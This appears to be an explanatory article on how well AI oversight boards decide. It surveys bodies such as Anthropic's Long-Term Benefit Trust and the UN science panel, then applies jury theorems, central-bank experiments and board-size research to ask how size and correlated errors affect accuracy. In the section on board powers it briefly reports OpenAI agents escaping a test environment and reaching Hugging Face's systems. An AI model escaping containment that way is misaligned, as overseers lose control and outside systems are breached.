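# How well large AI oversight boards decide when their members share backgrounds and interests

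## What are AI oversight boards, and what makes a decision sound?

An AI oversight board is a council, panel, committee or trust that reviews or decides on the conduct of companies that develop artificial intelligence. AI companies, governments and the United Nations have each set up such boards, which range in size from four or five members to several dozen. A multi-stakeholder board takes its members from several affected groups, such as industry, academia, civil society and government. How well a board decides depends partly on how well its members judge cases and partly on whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

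Suppose a developer wants to release a new model. Before training began, the developer committed in its safety policy not to release a model that can break into a well-defended computer network, without human help, in more than 5 of 100 simulated attempts. (The figures are invented.) An oversight board receives the test results and votes on whether to allow the release.

The board can get this wrong in two ways. It makes a false approval if it approves a model that exceeds the limit, and a false refusal if it blocks a model that is within the limit. A false approval might give criminals a tool for attacking hospitals. A false refusal might keep the hospitals' own security staff from using the model to find weak points first. Both errors can hurt people, and the number of votes an approval should need depends partly on how much harm each would do.

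### The boards and their powers

The table covers seven bodies, one of which is still only a plan.

| Board | Size | Who appoints members | Who pays | Powers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Oversight Board | 20 | Trustees whom Meta appoints | Meta, through a trust | Binding rulings on individual content; policy recommendations that Meta must answer | Active (July 2026) |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | 5 intended | Sitting trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | No funder stated at its founding; trustees hold no stake in Anthropic | Elects and removes a majority of Anthropic's directors | Active (November 2026) |
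| OpenAI Foundation board | Under a dozen (late 2025) | Sitting directors | The Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI | Appoints and removes the directors of OpenAI's operating company | In this role since October 2025 |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | 4 (2024) | The Foundation board | The Foundation | Can require safety measures and halt a release | Independent committee since September 2024 |
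| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 | UN General Assembly, on the Secretary-General's recommendation | The UN provides a secretariat | Advice only | Active (2026) |
| EU AI Act's scientific panel | Up to 60 | European Commission | European Commission | Advice, including formal alerts about systemic risks | Founding rules date from March 2025 |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Not announced | Not announced | The founding AI companies | Would set standards for testing, incident reports and auditors; enforcement powers not announced | Planned for launch by early 2027 |

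The rows on the two OpenAI bodies and the UN and EU panels show the terms each body started with, and membership may have changed since.

The large bodies mostly advise. The UN panel, for example, cannot give orders to developers. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel called this "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing human control, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* The EU panel can send a formal alert to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, but the Commission decides whether to act.

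Meta's Oversight Board is the only large body covered here with binding powers, and those powers are narrow. It describes itself as 20 experts who rule on individual pieces of content on Meta's platforms. It can only make recommendations on policy, which Meta must respond to but may decline. This arrangement gives the members no vote on whether Meta releases a model.

The oversight bodies closest to release decisions are small. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power, since its handful of members can halt a release. Anthropic's Trust acts indirectly, by electing company directors. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's announcement of the body, described five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and no financial interest in the company. They would elect a growing share of the directors, reaching a majority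 within four years. The directors would still make the important decisions, such as whether to deploy a particular system, and Anthropic did not expect the trustees to intervene in day-to-day matters or ordinary commercial strategy.

Anthropic's directors picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Sitting trustees have since chosen new ones in consultation with the company, according to Anthropic. In January 2026, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California, joined and two of the founding trustees left, CIOL reported. In October, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported another appointment. The company's revised share prospectus gives five as the intended number of trustees, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

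It is harder to establish how much the Trust controls, because its governing agreement was not public when Anthropic prepared to sell shares in autumn 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong that October, counted seven directors' seats, four of which belonged to the Trust. One of those four had been empty since May, so the Trust's appointees held three of the six filled seats, short of a majority, and Anthropic's chief executive could break a tie.

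Accounts also differ on whether the Trust can veto anything. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, says it can block important decisions. Anthropic's founding announcement mentions only a right to advance notice of certain actions, and loops infers that the trustees would then have to act through the directors they elect. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* similarly reads the prospectus as letting the trustees replace directors but not dismiss the chief executive directly. The narrower reading seems safer while the agreement remains private.

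The Trust's position also depends on other shareholders. Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors to seats the Trust doesn't fill. From the start, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, and *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the listed company has both the founders' 50.1% vote and the Trust's right to elect a majority of directors.

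The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would be a different kind of body because several competing developers would share it. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the plan, that the three companies meant to go ahead without government oversight. They are modelling it on FINRA, the organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) lists its likely tasks as setting standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors.

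The companies have not decided whether the Authority should test models itself, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects any industry-wide coordination on safety standards. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects to the comparison with FINRA, arguing that FINRA works because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it, whereas no agency would supervise the Authority.

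### A standard that exists before the vote

Measuring how often a board is right requires a standard of correctness that does not depend on how the board votes. Jury theorems, which are mathematical results about how often groups reach correct decisions, assume such a standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes their perspective as "epistemic rather than procedural", meaning that they concern whether a group gets the answer right, not whether everyone had a fair chance to take part. In a criminal trial, a guilty verdict is correct if the defendant committed the crime, whatever the jurors believe. In the release case, the correct vote depends only on what the model can do and the limit in the policy.

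This approach covers advice as well as orders. The encyclopedia defines group decisions broadly enough to include shared beliefs, and a belief is correct if it is true. If the UN panel reports that agents can escape a certain kind of test environment, that statement is right or wrong even though it binds nobody. The large advisory panels can therefore be assessed just as a committee that can stop a release can.

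A decision is sound if it is correct, given what could be known at the time, by a standard that existed before the board voted. Boards have to decide before all the facts are in, so it would be unfair to judge them on facts they could not have known.

Requiring members to set the standard first keeps them from fitting the limit to the result. Otherwise, if the invented model breaks into 7 networks out of 100, members could decide afterward that 10 was a more sensible limit and call their approval correct, and they could do the same with almost any score.

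The condition about what could be known separates soundness from luck. Suppose every available test puts the model at 2 successes in 100, the board approves it, and a year later somebody discovers an unforeseen technique that raises the figure to 30. The approval was sound, even if harm follows. If the tests had shown 9 successes and the board had approved the model anyway, the decision would have been unsound whether or not an attack ever came. "What could be known" has to include the results of tests that the board could reasonably have asked for. Otherwise members could protect themselves from criticism by not asking for tests.

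A year without incident after a release is therefore weak evidence that the decision was sound, which is one reason the boards' short track record is hard to score. Some of the powers in the table are even harder to assess. When Anthropic's trustees elect a director, nobody has a test, fixed in advance, for who the right person is. One possible test is whether the director later votes to stop a model that exceeds the company's own limits, but it might take years to produce a single result.

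### Questions of fact and choices between values

When a board discusses whether a model is "safe enough", it can easily confuse questions of fact with choices between values, since both come up. Whether the model breaks into more than 5 networks in 100 is a question of fact, but setting the limit at 5 is a choice between values because it depends on how much danger people will accept in return for what the model offers.

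Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a clear example of a value choice when he explained how his company's approach to strict safeguards differs from Anthropic's. In a remark that Austin quotes, he said the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology's benefits and people's agency. No experiment could show that he is mistaken about that. Austin replies that nobody elected him to make the choice, and that most people would refuse the trade if asked. She cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if that meant slower AI development. The poll is evidence of what people want in general terms, but it doesn't establish what limit a board should write down, and it couldn't establish whether a given model exceeds one.

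The accuracy of a board's decision can be assessed only if the question has a correct answer. When the choice is between values, the case for wide membership is that the people who will live with a risk have a claim to a say in how much of it is acceptable, even if adding them makes the board no better at interpreting test results. On a question of fact, fair representation does not by itself make the answer more accurate. Adding a member of hospital staff improves the board's factual judgement if that person knows something the others do not, such as how slowly hospitals repair known weaknesses in their software.

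Some philosophers would dispute this division because they hold that moral questions also have true answers. If so, a board could be more or less accurate even about acceptable risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is controversial whether attitudes other than beliefs can be correct. Whichever side is right, there is no agreed way to check an answer about acceptable risk, so nobody can count how often a board gets one wrong.

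A vote on a release usually mixes the two kinds of question. For example, four members might be considering the chance that a model contributes to a serious attack within a year. Ana and Ben both put it at 1 in 1,000, which Ana finds tolerable and Ben does not. Carla and Dev would both tolerate 1 in 1,000, but Carla estimates the chance at 1 in 10,000 and Dev at 1 in 100. Ana and Carla vote to approve, and Ben and Dev vote to refuse. You can't tell from this tie that more testing might bring Carla and Dev together but would not settle Ana and Ben's disagreement. To measure this board's accuracy, an observer would have to ask the members for their estimates separately from their votes.

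The planned Standards Authority would face both kinds of question at different stages. ETV Bharat reports that the Authority's main role would be to set practical benchmarks for the safety promises the three companies have already made publicly. Setting a benchmark involves deciding how much risk to allow, and Austin's complaint about missing representation is strongest at this stage. Checking whether a model meets the benchmark is mainly a factual task, so the auditors' skill and independence matter more than whom they represent.

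Values still affect the factual stage, because members must decide how much evidence they need before they approve, and a member who fears false approvals will ask for more. But once a board has settled the limit and the burden of proof, it has a question that it can answer correctly or incorrectly.

### Competence and two kinds of error

A member's competence, written *p*, is the probability that the member, judging alone, picks the correct option. A member who reviews many cases whose answers the examiners already know, and gets 80% of them right, has a competence of about 0.8. A member who decided by tossing a fair coin would have a competence of 0.5.

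A single figure for competence does not distinguish false approvals from wrongful refusals. Suppose 10 of 100 models exceed the limit. A member who approves everything is right 90 times, for a competence of 0.9, but falsely approves all 10 dangerous models. A more careful member stops 9 of the 10 dangerous models and wrongly refuses 18 of the 90 acceptable ones. This member is right 81 times (9 plus 72), for a lower competence of 0.81, despite falsely approving only one dangerous model.

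The arithmetic behind this is simple. Overall competence is an average of a member's competence in each type of case, weighted by how common that type is:

*p* = (share of models over the limit × chance of refusing them) + (share within the limit × chance of approving them)

For the careful member, this gives 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.81. For the member who approves everything, it gives 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Some jury theorems therefore set a stricter condition. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, each judge must be more likely right than wrong both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. The member who approves everything fails this test because they are always wrong about dangerous models. For an oversight board, the rates of false approval and false refusal are more informative than *p* alone, especially when dangerous models are rare.

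How much a second member adds depends on which cases that member gets wrong. Errors are independent if one member's mistake does not make another member's mistake more likely. If two members are each wrong in 20 cases out of 100 and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in about 4 cases out of 100, since 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. In most cases where one member is wrong, the other will be right and can object.

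Errors are correlated if they tend to occur on the same cases. Suppose the same two members are both wrong in 12 cases out of 100. Each still has a competence of 0.8, so examining them one at a time would reveal no change. But when one of them is wrong, the other is now also wrong in 12 cases out of 20, or 60% of the time, compared with 20% if their errors were independent.

This sort of correlation can arise from a common cause, a factor that influences several members' judgements at once, such as a shared report or shared training. Members need not copy each other or bow to pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but the votes are still correlated if the voters have relied on the same evidence. If a laboratory's test misses a model's dangerous ability, members who read the laboratory's report will tend to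 approve the model, even if they never speak to each other.

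## Do larger boards decide better?

If members' errors are independent, those who judge a case correctly can usually outvote those who get it wrong, and this should happen more reliably on a larger board. The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet proved a version of this claim in 1785. Researchers have since studied real and simulated committees and found that adding members helps much less than his theorem predicts. Companies with larger boards also tend to have worse results.

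### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem covers a group that chooses between two options by simple majority, where one option is correct. It assumes that all members have the same competence, *p*, that *p* is above one half, and that the members' errors are independent. Under these assumptions, the chance that the majority is right rises as the group grows and approaches certainty. (The theorem compares groups with odd numbers of members, which cannot tie.)

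The formula adds up the chances of every outcome in which more than half of the members are right:

P(*n*, *p*) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

Here *n* is the number of members, *k* is the number who vote correctly, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* members out of *n*. For example, a board might have five members, each with a competence of 0.7. There are ten ways to pick three of them, so the chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², or 0.309. The chance that exactly four are right is 0.360, and the chance that all five are right is 0.168. These add up to 0.837, so the board is right about 84% of the time, even though each member is right only 70% of the time.

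The table gives the majority's chance of being right at several board sizes. Five is the intended size of Anthropic's Trust, and 21 and 41 are the odd numbers just above the sizes of Meta's Oversight Board and the UN panel.

| Members | Competence 0.7 | Competence 0.6 | Competence 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 68.3% | 31.7% |
| 21 | 97.4% | 82.6% | 17.4% |
| 41 | 99.6% | 90.3% | 9.7% |

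If each member is right 70% of the time, a board of five makes a mistake in about one case out of 6, a board of 21 in one out of 38, and a board of 41 in one out of 280.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased toward the truth. The more often you toss it, the less likely it is that most tosses come out wrong, because the expected number of correct votes grows in proportion to the size of the board, while the random variation around that number grows only with the square root of the size. Five members with a competence of 0.7 cast 3.5 correct votes on average, and the number typically varies by about 1, so they fairly often fall short of the three they need. Forty-one members cast 28.7 correct votes on average, with a typical variation of about 3, and need only 21, so they decide wrongly only when the number of correct votes falls below average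 by nearly three times the typical variation.

By the same arithmetic, larger boards decide worse when their members are right less than half the time. If each member is right in 40% of cases, a board of 41 is right in fewer than 10%, because a larger board follows its members' usual mistake more consistently.

Experts can easily do worse than a coin toss on one type of case while doing well overall. Suppose that 10% of models are dangerous, and that each board member approves 90% of the acceptable models but refuses only 40% of the dangerous ones. Each member is then right 85% of the time (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.9). If members' errors are independent within each type of case, going from one member to 21 raises overall accuracy to about 92%, because the board approves practically every acceptable model, but it lowers the share of dangerous models refused from 40% to 17%. With 41 members, overall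 accuracy would fall to about 91%, because the board would refuse fewer than 10% of the dangerous models and would have almost no mistakes left to correct on the acceptable ones.

Even where members are competent on every type of case, the theorem's conclusion that a large enough group almost never errs is hard to believe. According to the encyclopedia's entry, that conclusion is untenable, and a theorem that implies it may count as an argument against its own assumptions. The entry describes the more modest claim, that larger groups are more reliable, as easier to defend.

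### Members of unequal competence

Members of real boards differ in how well they judge, but this alone does not overturn the theorem. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, review results showing that the members' average competence can replace a common *p*. If the average stays above one half by some fixed amount, the group's accuracy still approaches 100% as the group grows. This holds even if the average falls toward one half, provided the gap shrinks more slowly than 1/√*n*.

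These results describe what happens as groups become very large, so they do not guarantee that adding two people to a small board will improve it. For example, a majority of three specialists, each with a competence of 0.9, is right 97.2% of the time. If two generalists join, each with a competence of 0.6, the board's accuracy falls to 94.3%, even though each generalist is right more than half the time.

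The newcomers can change the result only when the specialists split two to one and both newcomers side with the outnumbered specialist. If that specialist is right, the newcomers correct a wrong decision, which happens in about 1.0% of cases (0.027 × 0.36). If that specialist is wrong, they overturn a correct one, which happens in about 3.9% of cases (0.243 × 0.16). Adding the newcomers therefore lowers the board's accuracy by about 2.9 percentage points.

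There is a simple test for whether a pair of newcomers would help. If all existing members have competence *p*, the board has an odd number of members, and errors are independent, two newcomers with competence *q* improve the majority only if

*q*/(1 − *q*) > √(*p*/(1 − *p*))

The specialists' odds of being right are 9 to 1, so the newcomers need odds better than 3 to 1, or a competence above 0.75. If the existing members had a competence of 0.7, the newcomers would need only about 0.60. Newcomers can therefore be noticeably weaker than existing members and still help, but they must be more than slightly better than chance. The test is the same for every odd board size, although two extra votes seldom change a large board's decision.

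A larger expansion improves accuracy only if the benefit of outvoting individual errors exceeds the loss from lower competence. Five members with a competence of 0.8 are right 94.2% of the time. If the board grows to 21 and everyone's competence is 0.7, accuracy rises to 97.4%. At a competence of 0.6, accuracy falls to 82.6%, and even 41 members would reach only 90.3%. Anyone who wants to enlarge a board of strong specialists therefore needs a rough estimate of how competent the later candidates are.

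Boards with the same average competence can differ in how often they decide correctly. Arrhenius and Markström compare two three-member boards with an average competence of 0.7. If every member has a competence of 0.7, the board is right 78.4% of the time. If two members are always right and the third is right one time in ten, the board is always right, because the two perfect members outvote the third. Arrhenius and Markström caution against reading this as a benefit of mixing different people, since the strong members are solely responsible for the result.

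Adding members can also lower competence by leaving each of them less time to study a case. Arrhenius and Markström model a committee with a fixed salary budget, whose members start with a competence of 0.5 and improve steadily as they work. As an invented example, suppose ten hours of study raise competence by 0.1 and the budget covers 30 hours. One person working all 30 hours reaches 0.8. Three people working ten hours each reach 0.6, and their majority is right only 64.8% of the time.

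In this model, three people can overtake one only if each learns more than twice as fast as the person working alone. Colleagues might help each other learn that fast. In Arrhenius and Markström's example of a committee planning a railway bridge, a geologist's knowledge lets the engineer discard designs that the ground could not support. This gives a board a reason to recruit people who know different things and let them talk, though discussion may not have this effect in practice.

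### Can anyone tell who the better judges are?

Leaving weaker members off a board improves its decisions only if whoever appoints the board has a good idea of who they are. If the appointer cannot tell the three specialists from the two generalists in the earlier example and picks three of the five at random, the board will be right 88.6% of the time on average. Appointing all five raises this to 94.3%.

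Large differences in competence are fairly easy to detect. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a competence of 0.9 from one of 0.6 would take about 30 cases with known answers per candidate, but distinguishing 0.7 from 0.6 would take about 350. An oversight board that reviews a few model releases a year will not build up a record like that, and the correct answer may stay unknown long after each vote. Appointers could test candidates on old cases, which might screen out very weak judges, but they would still have to choose among the middling ones by credentials and reputation.

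This reply supports a somewhat larger board when good candidates are hard to tell apart, but not adding people whom everyone expects to be weak on the question at hand. The case for including them would have to be that they are entitled to a say in how much risk is acceptable.

### Evidence from central banks

A central bank's monetary policy committee, which sets interest rates, is a useful comparison for an AI oversight board because it often has a target before it votes and because experimenters can imitate its task in a laboratory. In *Leadership in Groups*, Blinder and Morgan (2008) recruited 252 undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley, to play central banker in a simulated economy. All of them had taken at least one macroeconomics course.

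Each game lasted 20 simulated quarters. The economy started with unemployment at 5% and inflation at 2%, and the students had to keep both figures there by raising or lowering the interest rate. At a random point in the first ten quarters, a lasting change in demand pushed unemployment up or down by 0.3 percentage points. Smaller random movements made this change hard to spot. Students began each quarter with 100 points and lost ten for every percentage point by which unemployment or inflation missed its target. They lost another ten each time they changed the interest rate. The students played 12 games alone, then 12 in a group of four or eight that could talk freely, then 12 more alone.

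Groups did clearly better than individuals, averaging 86.6 points against 81.1. In Blinder and Morgan's earlier experiment at Princeton (2005), groups of five averaged 88.3 against 85.3 for individuals. Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot (2005), in *Committees Versus Individuals*, also found that committees of five beat individuals, using students at the London School of Economics. Groups therefore seem to have a fairly solid advantage over individuals, at least on this task.

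Doubling the size of the group added little to its score. Groups of eight scored 2.3 points more than groups of four, partly because the larger groups happened to contain stronger students. Once Blinder and Morgan adjusted for the members' average score when playing alone, the difference shrank to 1.3 points. When they also adjusted for the score of each group's best player, it fell to 1.0 point, which could easily be due to chance.

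Blinder and Morgan looked for the source of this small advantage and found that larger groups changed the interest rate slightly less often (0.27 fewer changes per game, against an average of about 2.25), so they incurred fewer penalties. Larger groups did not react to the change in demand any sooner, and their first move was no more likely to be in the right direction. A group of six might have beaten both sizes, or a group of 12 might have done much better than either. Blinder and Morgan also point out that all their students did the same job, whereas members of a real committee can specialise, so adding members may keep helping up to a larger size.

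The experiment also gives indirect evidence on whether it helps to identify the best judge beforehand. In about half of the sessions, the student with the highest score in the solo games became the group's leader. These leaders had outscored their colleagues by 10.8 points on average, yet their groups did no better than groups without a leader. The test was weak because the leaders, who received double pay, only announced the group's decisions and broke ties, which were rare. Giving the top scorer a little extra authority was therefore not enough to help, but the experiment doesn't show whether excluding the weakest students would have helped.

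Outside the laboratory, researchers have compared the size of rate-setting committees with inflation across countries. *Too many Cooks?* covers more than 30 countries from 1960 to 2000 and finds that inflation was lowest where committees had about seven to ten members and higher where they were smaller or larger. A later version, with data up to 2006, put that range at about five to nine. Erhart, Lehment and Vasquez-Paz, in *Monetary policy committee size and inflation volatility*, studied 75 countries and found that inflation strayed further from its trend where committees had fewer than five members than where they had five.

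These comparisons are consistent with the idea that very small committees decide worse because of their size. They cannot establish it, because a country with a four-member committee probably differs from one with a nine-member committee in many other ways. Many central banks seem to have settled near the middle of the range. In 2024, committees at banks with an inflation target averaged 9.5 members, according to Central Banking's *MPCs largest in inflation-targeting central banks*.

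A committee's membership may matter as well as its size. Costa and Guillen (2024) collected data on 439 people who served on the committees of 16 inflation-targeting central banks between 1999 and 2018. Inflation was lower where a higher proportion of members held MBAs or master's degrees in economics. *Too many Cooks?* found no such effect of composition, and both studies are correlational. For example, a country that takes inflation seriously might appoint more economists and also have lower inflation for other reasons.

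### Evidence from company boards

Research on companies is less favourable to large boards. In *Higher market valuation of companies with a small board of directors*, Yermack (1996) studied 452 large US industrial corporations between 1984 and 1991. He measured their value by Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the value of its assets. Companies with larger boards had a lower Q, even after he adjusted for company size, industry, growth opportunities and other differences.

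The decline was concentrated among the smaller boards. In Yermack's 1994 working paper, *The Superior Performance of Companies with Small Boards of Directors*, which used 792 companies, company value fell as boards grew from four to ten directors and then levelled off. Eisenberg, Sundgren and Wells (1998), in *Larger Board Size and Decreasing Firm Value in Small Firms*, found a similar pattern among 879 mostly small Finnish companies, whose boards had a median of three members. The companies' profitability relative to their industry fell as boards grew from two members to six.

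Poor results may cause large boards, because a company in trouble might add directors to get help. Eisenberg and colleagues checked whether boards had grown after bad years and found no significant sign of it. But differences between companies that no researcher has recorded might still affect both their boards and their profits. Eisenberg and colleagues also note that Bhagat and Black could reproduce Yermack's result with his measure of performance but not with others.

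A German law allows a better test because it forces some companies to enlarge their boards. German companies have a supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the executives. Since 1976, companies with 2,000 to 10,000 employees in Germany have needed at least 12 supervisory directors, and those with 10,000 to 20,000 have needed at least 16. A company with 10,100 employees should otherwise be much like one with 9,900, so a sudden difference in performance at the 10,000 threshold would probably be due to the larger board.

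Jenter, Schmid and Urban (2023), in *Does Board Size Matter?*, used this threshold to study 67 companies with 7,500 to 12,500 German employees from 1987 to 2016. Return on assets, which is operating profit as a share of what the company owns, dropped by two to three percentage points at the threshold, compared with a sample average of about 7%. Tobin's Q dropped by around 0.20, compared with an average of 1.35. Jenter and colleagues repeated the profit analysis at eight other employee numbers where the law changes nothing, and found no significant drop at any of them.

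They also compared large and smaller companies when the law came in. Among 38 companies with more than 10,000 employees, the median board grew from 13 members to 20. Among 38 smaller companies, it grew from 9 to 12. Return on assets fell by 1.3 to 2.0 percentage points in the larger companies relative to the smaller ones. An advantage of this comparison is that companies had little time to cut staff to avoid the new rule.

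The samples are small and some of the estimates are hard to believe, so the direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. Many companies below the threshold had chosen large boards voluntarily, so Jenter and colleagues separately estimated the effect on companies that had large boards only because of the law. They found that a large board lowered these companies' returns by about five to six percentage points, which would wipe out most of an average company's return, but they advise caution about this figure. When they followed individual companies across the threshold, the drop was only 1.2 to 1.5 points and could have been due to chance.

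Why the larger boards did worse is also unclear. Expansion may dilute competence. Directors who joined after a company crossed the threshold were more often busy with other boards and less likely to have executive experience or a doctorate, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Larger boards were no slower to replace the chief executive and did not pay executives more, but they did seem to approve worse acquisitions. When companies announced an acquisition, the share prices of those just above the threshold did 1.5 to 3.2 percentage points worse over five trading days than those of companies just below it.

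### What carries over to AI boards

A company's value doesn't measure whether its board decides correctly. If an oversight board refuses to release a profitable model because it exceeds a safety limit, the company's returns may fall even though the decision is sound. A careless board could make the same company look better for years. We therefore cannot use Yermack's findings or the German ones to estimate how many false approvals a board of a given size would make.

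The acquisition results are closer to AI oversight because a German supervisory board usually has to approve a major purchase, much as a safety committee might have to approve a release. But the change in share price reflects only what investors guess, within a few days, about whether the purchase was wise. There is no standard set before the vote for judging which purchases are correct.

The German boards also resemble multi-stakeholder boards in that shareholders and employees each choose half of the members. Companies on both sides of the 10,000-employee threshold split their seats this way, so the comparison isolates the effect of more seats. The poor results therefore don't show whether mixed representation helps or harms.

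Blinder and Morgan's experiment fits the definition of a sound decision better, because the targets and the scoring rule were set before anyone played. However, the students got far more feedback than an AI board does, which limits the experiment as a guide. They saw the effects of each interest rate within a few simulated quarters and played dozens of games. Members of an AI board may wait years to learn whether they were right about a model, if they ever find out, so they have fewer chances to correct one another's misunderstandings.

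The evidence is most relevant to small bodies such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Trust. The experiments and the comparisons between countries suggest that such a body would lose little by growing to seven or nine members, and might gain slightly. The studies offer much less evidence about panels of 40 or 60. Most of the committees studied had fewer than 20 members, and all of them made decisions, while the big AI panels mainly give advice. A large panel can also divide a report among specialists, and Blinder and Morgan expected extra members to remain useful when work is divided that way.

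### How far the evidence falls short of the theorem

Condorcet's theorem predicts that doubling the size of a small group can make it much more accurate. If members err independently and each is right 70% of the time, a group of four that breaks ties with a coin toss would be right 78.4% of the time and a group of eight 87.4%, a gain of nine percentage points. In the Berkeley experiment, groups of eight made their first move in the right direction about one percentage point less often than groups of four. The margin of error was between seven and eight points either way, so a nine-point gain is unlikely. But if the students were right 90% of the time on their own, the theorem would predict a gain of only 2.5 points, which the experiment was too small to detect.

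The company studies conflict more sharply with the theorem, which implies that adding equally competent and independent members never makes a majority less accurate. If larger company boards do decide worse, at least one of the theorem's assumptions must be false for them. The extra directors may be less competent, or each director may put in less effort when there are more colleagues to rely on.

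Correlated errors are a plausible explanation for the Berkeley result. Everyone in a group watched the same figures, so a random jump in unemployment that misled one student could easily have misled the other seven. Weaker members cannot explain the result, because the students in the larger groups were, if anything, slightly more able.

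## What happens when members make the same mistakes?

A board can outvote a mistake only if most of its members avoid it. Researchers have modeled shared mistakes in several ways, and their results differ considerably on how much accuracy a board loses and whether it can be too large.

### Why a secret ballot isn't enough

Even in a secret ballot, a common cause can lead members to the same wrong answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides common causes into shared evidence, shared influences on how people think (such as a method or a hypothesis), and shared conditions unrelated to the case (such as noise or heat). Members of an oversight board might all read one laboratory's report, use the same statistical methods, and vote after the same ten-hour meeting.

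Suppose a board reviews 100 models that all exceed the safety limit, and its members rely on a laboratory's reports. The reports are sound for 80 of the models but miss the dangerous ability in the other 20. Each member votes correctly 90% of the time after reading a sound report and 20% of the time after reading a misleading one. On average, each member votes correctly on 76 of the 100 models (72 plus 4).

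The members vote in secret and never discuss the cases, so Ana's vote has no effect on Ben's. But they read the same report, so if Ana voted wrongly, Ben probably did too. Of Ana's 24 wrong votes, 16 follow a misleading report, so learning that she was wrong raises the chance that the report was misleading from 20% to 67%. This in turn raises the chance that Ben is wrong from 24% to 57%.

The same reasoning applies to correct votes, so common causes usually make members' votes positively correlated. They also limit how much adding members can help. A board of five would be right about 80.5% of the time and a board of 41 about 80.0%. Both boards are nearly always right when the report is sound and nearly always wrong when it is misleading, so their accuracy is close to the share of reports that are sound.

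### The effective number of members

The loss is easiest to calculate when members give numerical estimates and the board takes the average. For example, each member might estimate how many of 100 networks a model could break into. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth the same as a smaller number of independent ones. If all *n* estimates are equally precise and every pair of errors has the same correlation, ρ, the effective number of members is

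*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

To see where this comes from, divide each member's error into a part that everyone shares and a part that is the member's own. If the variance of each error (the average squared error, for unbiased estimates) is σ², the shared part has variance ρσ² and the personal part has variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging *n* estimates divides the personal variance by *n* but leaves the shared variance as it was:

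variance of the average = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*n*

The average of *m* independent estimates would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for *m* gives the formula above.

If a typical member's estimate is off by 4 networks, the average of 40 independent estimates would typically be off by about 0.6. If the members' errors had a correlation of 0.3, the average would typically be off by about 2.3, and adding more members could not bring that below about 2.2.

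The table applies the formula to the sizes of Anthropic's Trust, Meta's Oversight Board, the UN panel and the EU panel at its largest.

| Members | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 8.2 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 60 | 8.7 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| No limit | 10.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

If members' errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, a group of forty is equivalent to about three independent members. This effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, or 3.3, however large the group. Doubling a group from four to eight raises it only from 2.1 to 2.6. A correlation of that size could explain why doubling the groups in the Berkeley experiment helped so little.

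Experts' opinions are often more closely correlated than this. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) describes a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its yearly page sales from the same five pieces of information. The average correlation between two people's forecasts was 0.60. In other studies the paper cites, the average was 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting.

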